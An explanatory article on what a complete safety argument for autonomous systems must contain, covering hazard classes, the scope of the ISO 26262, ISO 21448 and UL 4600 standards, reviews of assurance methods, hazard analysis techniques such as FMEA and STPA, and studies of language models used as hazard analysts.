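# What a complete safety argument for an autonomous system must contain

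## What a safety argument is and which hazards it must cover

A safety argument sets out why a machine is safe enough to operate. It links evidence, such as test results, calculations and maintenance records, to a claim about how the machine will behave. Safety arguments are harder to write for autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and mobile robots, which sense their surroundings and choose their actions without a person directing each one. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that the usefulness of these systems depends on their ability to respond to the unexpected, which also makes them hard to vouch for.

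A safety case is a record of the argument, its evidence and its stated assumptions that other people can review. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts the usual definition, which comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Under this definition, a safety case gives organised reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe when people use it for a particular purpose in a particular operating environment. For autonomous systems, most of the difficulty comes from the operating environment.

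### A small argument about a shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs a fixed route through a university campus and passes one pedestrian crossing. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm, and the obvious one here is that the shuttle cannot detect people on the crossing. This causes no harm while the crossing is empty. When somebody steps out, engineers call the situation a hazardous event, and any resulting injury is the harm. For road vehicles, ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. More pedestrians raise the probability, and a higher speed raises the severity.

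A claim is a statement about the shuttle that could turn out true or false. Evidence is whatever somebody can inspect in its support, and the argument is the reasoning that joins the two. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top:

```
CLAIM 0  The shuttle is acceptably safe at the crossing
|        for as long as it is in service.
|        Assumptions: at most 20 km/h, daylight, no ice
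|
+-- CLAIM 1  Inside its operating domain, it stops for
|   |        anyone on the crossing.
|   +-- 1a  It detects a person at least 12 m away.
|   |       Evidence: detection tests at the crossing
|   +-- 1b  It stops within 8 m of detecting one.
|   |       Evidence: brake tests, wet and dry
|   +-- 1c  No single fault disables 1a or 1b unnoticed.
|           Evidence: fault analysis
|
+-- CLAIM 2  Outside its operating domain, it notices and
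|            parks where it endangers nobody.
|            Evidence: trials in fog and at dusk
|
+-- CLAIM 3  Claims 1 and 2 stay true in service.
             Evidence: brake inspections, incident reports
```

The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. The split between claims 1 and 2 follows the model argument of Hawkins and colleagues, which also starts from safety throughout operational life and then divides into operation inside and outside the defined context.

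Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on its assumptions. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. If its computer and brakes need half a second to respond, it travels 2.8 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 3 metres per second squared then takes another 5.1 metres, for a total just under 8. On ice the braking might be half as strong, and the total grows to about 13 metres, which is more than the 12 metres in claim 1a. The argument therefore fails on ice, so somebody has to keep the shuttle off it, as the driver would on an ordinary bus.

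### What the operator used to do

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) identify four jobs that engineers have historically left to the driver. Without a driver, the vehicle or its support staff must do them.

A safety argument must cover whether the system can notice things nobody planned for. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, can miss a feature that its training data lacked. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow. If few people in the data wore yellow, the system may not recognise the worker as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

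The system must also enforce its own limits. An aircraft's safety case can assume that pilots stay out of extreme weather, because they are supposed to. An autonomous system has to refuse to start when conditions are unsuitable, and it needs a tolerable response when a cloudburst arrives despite a sunny forecast. It must also interact safely with other road users, including fire crews and road workers whose conduct the designers cannot control. Finally, it must obey traffic law. In the US, a driving automation feature was recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen suggest that such a feature would probably count as an unreasonable risk even if a study found that it prevented rear-end collisions.

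Remote staff can take over some of this work for a time, though a large fleet cannot rely on them heavily. Much of what the driver does was also never written in any specification. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. For example, "Stop for anyone on the crossing" leaves open what to do about two students chatting at the kerb, or a steward waving the shuttle through, and a driver decides such cases from context.

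Removing the driver also disrupts the usual way of grading hazards. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, engineers grade each hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and by controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm). Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles. Where an alert driver could have prevented the harm, the vehicle now needs some other way to prevent it.

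### Eight classes of hazard

Sorting hazards by cause is useful because the cause largely determines which evidence is relevant. For example, brake tests don't show whether a vehicle is protected against hackers.

Faults, the oldest class, are broken components or mistakes in the hardware or software. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that makes a system dangerous even though nothing has broken. It causes dangerous behaviour only when a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, occurs. ISO's example is an automatic braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is poor perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

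The line between these two classes is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the remedies differ. Koopman and Widen report that a robotaxi drove into an articulated bus it was following. It had detected both halves of the bus, but tracked the front half and disregarded the rear. Whether that was a software defect or a functional insufficiency depends on what the specification required for articulated buses.

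Misuse means using the system in a way its maker did not intend, but without meaning harm, as when a passenger unbuckles a seat belt while the vehicle is moving. An attack is deliberate, such as breaking into the software or smashing a sensor. A system leaves its operating domain when it meets conditions it was not designed for, as a shuttle might on ice. Operation and maintenance covers what people do to and around the system after delivery, such as a technician refitting a camera slightly crooked or a remote assistant misreading a scene. The British standards body BSI draws a similar line in *PAS 1881:2020* between system safety, which developers build into the vehicle, and operational safety, which concerns the vehicle's interaction with its surroundings.

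The seventh class, harm to others without a crash, is easy to overlook. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that this interference caused an injury. But a vehicle that stops to lower its own risk of collision can delay an ambulance. The eighth class is change over time, when new road layouts, new kinds of vehicle or a software update undermine an argument that was sound at release.

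One event can fall into several classes. Koopman and Widen describe a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded robotaxis on a street unrelated to the concert. The robotaxis had lost a connection they relied on, and they blocked other people's way without hitting anything.

Three standards often come up in discussions of these hazards. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply only to road vehicles in series production. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for a whole vehicle that operates without human supervision. The table compares their scope with the eight classes. It draws on the scope statements from ISO and from UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), and on Koopman and Widen's comparison.

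| Hazard class | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Yes, its main subject | No, left to ISO 26262 | Yes, within the whole-vehicle case |
| Functional insufficiencies | No | Yes, its main subject | Yes |
| Misuse | Partly | Yes if foreseeable; deliberate abuse excluded | Yes, including foreseeable abuse |
| Attack | No, left to a security standard | No, left to a security standard | Partly: physical attack, and a security plan without details |
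| Leaving the operating domain | Only where a fault causes it | Partly: fallback and a lower-risk end state | Yes, through prompts about exceptional conditions |
| Operation and maintenance | Yes, as regards faults | Partly: field monitoring, remote assistance | Yes |
| Harm to others without a crash | No | Barely: the focus is on crashes | Partly: damage to property and the environment counts |
| Change over time | Partly: modifications to existing systems | Partly: monitoring after release | Yes, through measurements in operation |

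A "yes" means only that the topic is in scope. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and states in *Intent and key principles* that the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk.

The most consequential "no" is in the second row. ISO states that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with departures from it. A shuttle built exactly to a bad specification could therefore satisfy the standard and still run people over. ISO 21448 is meant to cover that hazard. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider neither standard enough for vehicles that drive themselves, and in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* they add UL 4600 and a newer ISO document on automated driving. Both standards are being revised, but their scopes have not changed so far. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles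 — Functional safety — Part 7* still leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has failed. Work on a new draft of ISO 21448 started in July 2026, and the scope given for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* repeats the 2022 wording.

### Three meanings of "complete"

People who call a safety argument complete may mean that it addresses every class of hazard, that it covers every stage of the system's life from design through operation and repair to scrapping, or that it supports every step of its reasoning, so that a reader who accepts the evidence has reason to accept the top claim. An argument can be complete in one of these senses and fail badly in another.

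ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018) covers the life cycle well, from development through production, operation and service to decommissioning, but only for hazards that come from malfunctions. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues looks beyond malfunctions but covers fewer stages. They call for separate confidence arguments where reasoning tends to be weak, such as on whether the identified hazards are sufficient, and they give operation outside the intended context its own branch of the safety argument. Their activities end before deployment, and they leave safety management in service to others.

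The shuttle's tree shows the third kind of gap. Claim 2 is that the shuttle notices whenever it has left its operating domain, and the evidence comes from trials in fog and dusk. Nobody tested it on ice, where its stopping distance is too long. The trials therefore don't support the claim for ice, even though the tree looks complete because every branch has evidence under it.

### Why nobody can prove a list of hazards exhaustive

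To prove that a list of hazards is exhaustive, an engineer would have to show that it includes every dangerous situation the system can meet. That proof needs a description of the environment that defines which situations are possible. The rules of a board game provide one, but people have to write the description of a street from what they have seen and can imagine. A proof can then establish that the list covers the description, but not that the description covers the street. Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for cases where a model contains no knowledge of something relevant, and they observe that resolving it takes measures from outside the system.

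Combinations of conditions make the problem harder, since twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, low sun or a parked van, already give more than a million combinations. Burton and McDermid consider triggering conditions that arise from complex interactions between a system and its surroundings difficult if not impossible to predict. A computer could work through a million known combinations, so the main obstacle is the conditions nobody has listed.

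Whether long experience can fill in the list of hazards instead depends on how the hazards are distributed. Koopman and Widen warn of a heavy tail, a very large number of different hazards that each turn up very rarely. Take two imaginary fleets that both meet a dangerous situation once every 1,000 km on average, so the overall rate can't distinguish them. The first has ten kinds of hazard, each arising once in 10,000 km. In a million kilometres of testing, engineers will see each kind about a hundred times and can fix them all. The second fleet has 10,000 kinds, each arising once in 10 million km. In the same distance, its engineers will see only about 950 of them. Even if they fix all of those perfectly, the fleet will still meet a dangerous situation roughly every 1,100 km, and nearly every one will be new to them.

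So a safety argument has to rest on a weaker claim than that every hazard has been found. Under ISO 21448, developers search for unknown dangerous scenarios and then argue that those still undiscovered are improbable enough. Burton and McDermid accept this aim but object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "enough". They also think it is inevitable that some triggering conditions in complex systems will remain unknown, so they propose resilience, the ability to absorb events that nobody foresaw. Koopman and Widen object that the standard allows for improvement after release but presumes that the risk is already acceptable on the first day.

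Developers can also restrict the environment in which the system operates. Burton and McDermid point out that fully autonomous systems already run in some railways and factories, where the surroundings are relatively controlled. If the shuttle's operator fenced the route and put gates at the crossing, the list of hazards would be shorter and much easier to defend, though it would have to include someone propping a gate open.

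## What reviews of existing assurance methods have found

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so engineers build safety arguments from methods that each support the safety claim for only some kinds of hazard. Several groups have compared these methods. Some drew on safety cases from their own work, while others searched publication databases or compared guidance documents, so their findings carry different weight.

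### Five common arguments

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) describe mistakes in safety cases they had encountered, mainly for driverless ground vehicles. They discuss five common arguments: compliance with a standard, proven in use, field testing, simulation and formal verification (mathematical proof). Koopman also published excerpts online, including *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) and *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). These safety cases were not a random sample, so they can show that a mistake occurs but not how often.

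A company can follow a standard and still learn little about safety if the standard covers something else. In the US, passenger vehicles must meet federal safety standards, but these concentrate on mechanical and electrical matters, so compliance leaves most of the software unexamined. The problem with controllability gets worse when a company fits an autonomy kit to an ordinary car. According to Kane and colleagues, the kit's makers may never see the car's original safety analysis, and then have to guess which of the driver's skills to reproduce, such as pressing harder on the pedal when the brakes lose power assistance. They advise such teams to treat defects from comparable production cars as credible faults, such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

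"Proven in use" means that a component has run for so long with so few failures that engineers trust it in a new system. But the new system may use it differently. Ariane 5's designers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket on this basis. To avoid requalifying the unit, they left in a software function that only Ariane 4 needed, which contributed to the failure of Ariane 5 flight 501.

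The service record can also be wrong. If a mechanical interlock catches a component's faults and nobody reports them, the component appears never to fail, and somebody may then remove the interlock to save money. Kane and colleagues see aspects of this in the accidents with Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. When a driverless car is being tested, the backup is usually a human safety driver, so a company that wants to remove the driver needs an accurate count of how often the driver stepped in.

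One rule of thumb is that field testing must last three to ten times the acceptable average interval between dangerous failures. If the campus shuttle is allowed one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a single shuttle running 12 hours a day would need nearly 70 years to reach even the lower figure. Any repair might introduce a new fault, so the count goes back to zero after each repair unless engineers can rule out new faults by analysis. The usual statistics also treat failures as independent, although every vehicle in a fleet has the same software defects. Kane and colleagues give the example of Halloween, when a whole fleet meets strange-looking pedestrians on the same evening.

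Simulation makes up for the shortage of test hours, but engineers must decide what to simulate. They still have to drive as far as before to discover rare events, although they can do much of that driving in an ordinary car with a human driver. Rerunning the same scenarios and fixing bugs until everything passes shows only that the system is free of the bugs those scenarios can expose. Kane and colleagues ask whether the assumptions behind a formal verification proof might fail in an unusual case.

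How much stronger five arguments are together than one alone depends on where their premises come from. If engineers take both the simulated scenarios and the assumptions of the proof from one list of hazards, neither the simulations nor the proof will cover a hazard missing from that list.

### Learned components and the "4+1" principles

Engineers often summarise the core of software safety in "4+1" principles, four about the software and one about confidence in it, and all five are harder to apply to learned components.

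Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that formal methods traditionally assume people can determine what a system does through how they design and build it. With a learned component, the design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

*TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports on a British and Japanese project on gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, drawing on published work and the project's own preliminary research. It found that pointwise robustness, a popular kind of proof, does not support a claim that the system is robust. If a vehicle correctly classifies a photograph of a pedestrian, the proof establishes that no change to the pixels, up to some small size, will alter the answer. The proof does not cover the different photograph that the next pedestrian produces.

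The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG, 2022), part of a professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, adds the problem of silent failure, where a component gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The table combines these observations with the five principles.

| Principle | In conventional software | In a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements address the software's contribution to hazards | Engineers can write "brake within half a second" | Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like |
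| 2. The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down | Each part of the design traces back to a requirement | The training data carry much of the intent, including any gaps |
| 3. The software satisfies its requirements | Tests and proofs refer to written logic | Tests sample the inputs, and pointwise proofs cover small regions around them |
| 4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | They can often trace a failure through the code | A confident wrong answer may raise no alarm |
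| +1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Standards demand more rigorous techniques for more critical software | For many objectives, engineers have no settled way to scale the effort |

The gap in the first row causes many of the problems in the rows below, because people can't show that software meets a requirement they can't state. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some algorithms, such as those for vision, may be inherently impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They are more hopeful about other learned components, such as route planners, for which people could in principle state suitable properties.

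SASWG also describes a 2017 attempt to adapt the principles. It rewords the second, so that the detailed design must "embody the intent" of the safety requirements, and adds a sixth for software whose behaviour nobody can predict at design time. Under the sixth principle, developers should consider how changes in the software's behaviour affect its surroundings, but no method is given for doing so.

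Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to rely less on any one learned component by adding monitors and dissimilar backups. They warn against assuming that the backups fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if half the pedestrians one detector misses are wearing dark clothes at dusk, and the other detector misses all of those too, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 2,000. That is 500 times as often, although each detector's own test results are unchanged.

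### Comparing one checklist with another

SASWG wrote its own list of safety objectives for all kinds of autonomous systems, published as SCSC-153B. The 2022 edition has 44 objectives, of which 19 concern single computations, such as recognising an object, 11 concern how the surrounding design tolerates mistakes, and 14 concern the whole machine. The group compared its list, and the way the list is organised, with other people's to look for omissions.

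One comparison covered six frameworks for whole systems, including Waymo's and Uber's safety frameworks and the 12 safety elements of the US road safety regulator. None had a top-level heading for external things the machine is meant to work with, such as a control centre or other vehicles in the fleet. SASWG gave these a category of its own, which seems sensible given the robotaxis in the previous section that were stranded after losing their phone network. But SASWG acknowledges that the other frameworks deal with such things implicitly, so the finding is about the frameworks' headings and not about what their users do.

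A match between two lists can be just as misleading. SASWG also checked its objectives against a 1996 list of requirements for a standard on neural networks. The older list requires reviewers to investigate a network's behaviour over the whole range of possible inputs. The corresponding SASWG objective requires verification "with an appropriate level of coverage", and users must justify what they mean by "appropriate". The weaker requirement is understandable, because even for small greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. But the two entries count as a match even though the SASWG objective leaves the amount of coverage to the developer. SASWG cautions, about another of its comparisons, that satisfying a matching objective may not supply enough evidence.

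The comparisons are also becoming outdated. SASWG does not intend to update the supporting document that now contains them, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), though it still reviews new guidance informally. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), which contains the objectives themselves, focuses on autonomy and machine learning. It does not cover staff competence or general safety engineering, which are left to other guidance, so a developer who works through the objectives has covered only part of a safety case.

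### What a database search turned up

Müller, Jung and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart selected publications more systematically for *Safeguarding autonomous systems*. They searched the databases IEEE Xplore and ScienceDirect for publications from January 2016 to early April 2020 whose titles or metadata combined variants of "autonomy" and "safe". They included 204 publications and discussed 40, leaving out those that repeated an approach already covered or did not contribute fully to their research questions. The 40 deal with road vehicles, aircraft, vessels, industrial robots and medical systems.

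Müller and colleagues found no single architecture that meets all relevant safety requirements across these fields, and they leave open whether one is possible. Most usefully, they record the assumptions behind each approach, some of which are shown in the table.

| Approach | Field | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Control architecture | Railways | Self-tests detect faults |
| Monitoring with preset emergency actions | Drones | Hazard detection is reliable, and risks stay as engineers judged them during design |
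| Planning of provably safe paths in real time | Cars | Obstacles are static |
| Proof of collision avoidance in roundabouts | Cars | The vehicle has the exact position and speed of other road users |
| Training a controller with a cautious simulator | Ground vehicles | The simulator never passes an unsafe controller |
| Hazard analysis during design | Ferries | The number of possible accidents and hazards is fixed |

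Several of these assumptions remove the hardest part of the problem. A proof that assumes the car knows a cyclist's exact position does not apply when the car overlooks that cyclist at a roundabout, even though the mathematics is correct. One team did check every safety constraint for an inspection drone that had to keep its distance from obstacles. Müller and colleagues say this was possible because there were few constraints, which kept the computation manageable.

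*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2024 workshop where 30 participants discussed 11 case studies. One concerns a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including some on collision avoidance and grip force, and checked them with proofs, simulation, run-time monitors and a physical test rig. The monitors caught faults that the engineers had injected, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. Kane and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in road vehicles.

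In other cases, the system's surroundings make some evidence hard to get. A drone that inspects underground mines has no satellite navigation and must find its own way back and land if it loses its signal. In the worst case, a collision with the mine's equipment could start a fire or cause an explosion. The drone's developers therefore relied on laboratory experiments and a simulated mine as well as hazard analysis. A US defence research project studied an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes or cables, in currents that engineers can only partly model. The team verified parts of the complete control loop and neural networks that interpret the sonar images. By contrast, the study of a simulated warehouse checked one safety property, the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator.

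Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. They add that techniques for some of the problems are well known in academia but have not become routine in industry. Their cases do not represent industry as a whole, however. The organisers came from two research communities, one of which specialises in formal methods, so the cases feature teams that do a lot of verification.

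### Agreement between the reviews, and the trouble with counting papers

The reviews agree that every method depends on assumptions about the machine's surroundings, and that good evidence about a component does not by itself support a claim about the whole system. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests, because the reviews come from connected groups. A programme at the University of York helped fund TIGARS, and SASWG used the same programme's guidance as a benchmark. Cases such as the debris robot provide stronger support because engineers encountered the problem on a physical machine.

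None of this measures how well engineers control a particular hazard. The number of publications on a hazard is a poor substitute, because it depends heavily on how somebody searched. Müller and colleagues excluded papers on how security affects safety because other reviews had covered them, so a tally of their 40 papers would make attacks look neglected. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), which surveyed two decades of work on reusable designs and arguments, did find too little research on security's effect on safety. Both reviews can be right, since they looked at different literature.

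Even a perfect count of publications would measure only how much attention researchers give each topic. In the Stuttgart review, road vehicles had the most publications, and the most studied problem among them was planning movements safely, especially to avoid collisions. A topic may have many papers because it is important, well funded or hard to solve. It may have few because it is neglected, or because engineers solved the problem long ago and now manage it through routine inspections, as they do with a bus's brakes. If 50 papers all assume that the vehicle knows where everyone is, another paper with the same assumption doesn't help protect a pedestrian the vehicle fails to detect.

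Measuring how well the shuttle's operator controls the hazard at the crossing would require counting how often people step out and how often the shuttle fails to detect them, and recording what happens then. Researchers seldom connect safety techniques to their effects in this way. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how the reusable designs and arguments they surveyed improve claims about the safety of a whole system.

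## Hazard analysis: which hazards it finds and which it misses

Hazard analysis produces the list of hazards that the rest of a safety argument deals with. Engineers do much of it on paper, often before building anything, by asking in a set order what could go wrong. The common methods differ mainly in where the questions start.

### Four methods

Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divide it into four steps. Analysts choose the event to avoid, then work out which conditions could cause it and join them with "and" or "or". They break each condition down in the same way until they reach basic events, such as a sensor failing. Finally, they look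 for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events enough to cause the accident.

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) gives the example of a train that departs with its doors open. In the fault tree, one cut set, or combination of faults that causes the hazard, is a faulty optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors. If the encoder and the sensors share a power supply, they can fail together, much as two detectors can miss the same pedestrian. The tree shows this shared cause only if the analyst included the power supply.

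In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each component, the ways it can fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. They then rate how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses five-point scales, so its numbers run from 1 to 125. FMEA considers one cause at a time, so engineers often combine it with fault trees.

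A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended. A team of five or six people goes through the design and asks how each part could deviate from the specification, using guide words such as "no", "more" or "late". For the signal that tells a car how far away a pedestrian is, "more" means that the car places the pedestrian farther away than they are and so brakes late. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of that deviation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines an extended HAZOP with numerical fault trees to derive targets for learned components from a safety target for the whole system. Its case studies include a simulated underwater vehicle.

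System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands and treats an accident as a loss of control, whether or not a part broke. Nancy Leveson, who is also a critic of safety cases, has developed it since 2004. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what gives and receives each command, and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then work out how each of these unsafe control actions could happen.

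### Automatic braking, analysed twice

Suppose a car has a system that brakes for pedestrians when the driver does not. Part of an FMEA might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Image freezes | Car brakes late or not at all | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 |
| Detection software | Crashes and restarts | No detection for two seconds | 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |
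| Brake controller | Calculates too little pressure | Car hits the pedestrian at reduced speed | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 |
| Brake actuator | Sticks | No automatic braking | 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 |

An STPA of the same system would examine the command "apply the brakes":

| The command is | Unsafe case | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Car drives on towards a pedestrian | Driver's foot brushes the accelerator, and the controller treats this as an override |
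| Given in the wrong situation | Car brakes hard with a lorry close behind | Software takes a life-size advertisement for a person |
| Given too late | Car cannot stop in the remaining distance | Software waits for several matching images, and the pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
| Stopped too soon | Car moves off before the road is clear | Pedestrian bends down and disappears from the camera's view |

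A maintenance team can use the FMEA to see which parts to inspect, and managers can use its ranking. STPA has no step for ranking hazards, but its questions lead more directly to functional insufficiencies, cases where the system is dangerous although nothing has broken. This difference is one of emphasis, since an FMEA analyst could enter "misses a pedestrian" as a software failure, and an STPA analyst would also list a frozen camera among the causes of late braking. Neither table lists a driver who has come to trust the system and watches the road less.

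Waymo, which operates robotaxis, considers STPA important for complex systems because it may reveal dangerous interactions that older methods miss (Waymo 2020). The company also developed its own hazard analysis method for the software that determines how the car behaves.

### Studies that compared the methods on one system

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a very similar system, which warns the driver of a collision and then brakes if the driver does not respond. One analyst had already applied STPA, and a second applied FMEA using the same documents, without reviewing the first analyst's results. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst listed 21.

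The researchers matched 11 of the STPA hazards to 13 FMEA entries; the counts differ because the FMEA analyst had sometimes split what the STPA analyst treated as one hazard. Each analyst also missed many hazards that the other found, with 11 appearing only in the STPA list and eight only in the FMEA list. (A diagram in the paper shows nine STPA-only hazards, but the paper's detailed list and percentages fit 11.)

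The hazards that only one method found matter more than the totals. STPA alone listed cases where a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily. The hazards listed only by FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which shared the top risk priority number of 80, and an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. The FMEA analyst rated this attack as severe as a crash but very unlikely, so its risk priority number was only 15, though the researchers concede that these numbers can mislead.

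Neither analyst found any hazards from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But a driver who intervenes during automatic braking switches the system off for that situation, so a mistaken intervention seems an obvious example of such a hazard.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, including half of those on the STPA list (11 of 22). If that analyst also found half of all the hazards that exist, the total is 38, eight more than the 30 on the combined list. The real number missed is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two searches were independent. Both analysts worked from the same documents, so they probably tended to miss the same hazards.

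Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once to derive software safety requirements, with a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
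|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA came out ahead, but the shares in the first column add up to 100%. That would happen if the researchers counted a requirement again whenever a second method produced it. The figures therefore seem to measure each method's share of the total output, and we can't use them to work out how much all three missed. Only one group tried each combination of method and system, so a strong group could also have shifted the results.

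Other comparisons also favour STPA. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, where STPA found the causes in the official fault trees and others, including some in software. Another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, yielded 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. However, they caution that people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons of this kind. The same caution applies to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which introduces an extended version that also covers how developers train a learned component. Standard STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version did, but took less time.

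A better test would compare the listed hazards with those that later occurred. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) recommends such studies over a system's lifetime, but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead.

### Language models as analysts

Listing hazards is slow, so engineers have tried using language models to do it. In an early trial, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT apply STPA to automatic emergency braking. They found it too unreliable to work without a person, but thought that with careful design it might outperform human experts. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone and found weaknesses in both.

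Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, measured error rates on a much larger scale. They collected 3,000 cases of unintended acceleration from industrial car projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. The models had to describe the danger in a given situation, then rate its severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine a safety level under ISO 26262.

The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk but scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on the chain of events leading to harm. No model assigned the right safety level in more than 53% of cases. The best score was 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. By comparison, two engineers who independently reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90% of them.

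The most dangerous mistake is to decide that a hazard needs no safety level when it does, because engineers would then handle it through ordinary quality management. The models made this mistake in 14.9% of the cases that needed a level. When the researchers told them to write out their reasoning first, the rate rose to 41.0%. For the most critical cases in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than real hazard analysis in one respect, because the researchers supplied both the malfunction and the situation.

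*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that when models were queried repeatedly on STPA tasks, the share of correct items they found levelled off at around 92%, while additional queries kept adding wrong ones.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists typical faults of tools that use language models for hazard analysis, including references to safety standards that do not exist and requirements too vague to test. The paper's own tool creates an empty slot for each of STPA's four questions about every command, so the model cannot skip one. With models from five vendors, it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the slots come from a control diagram that a language model also draws. If the model leaves the remote operator out of the diagram, the analysis will contain nothing about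 remote operation, even with every slot filled.

### The heavy tail

Some hazards escape every method because nobody has thought of the situation in which they arise. How much this matters depends on the total risk from those situations, which Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) could be large. If that risk is spread across a heavy tail of rare surprises, developers who fix failures as they appear in test drives keep removing hazards that were unlikely to recur anyway, and the overall risk may stop falling before it reaches an acceptable level.

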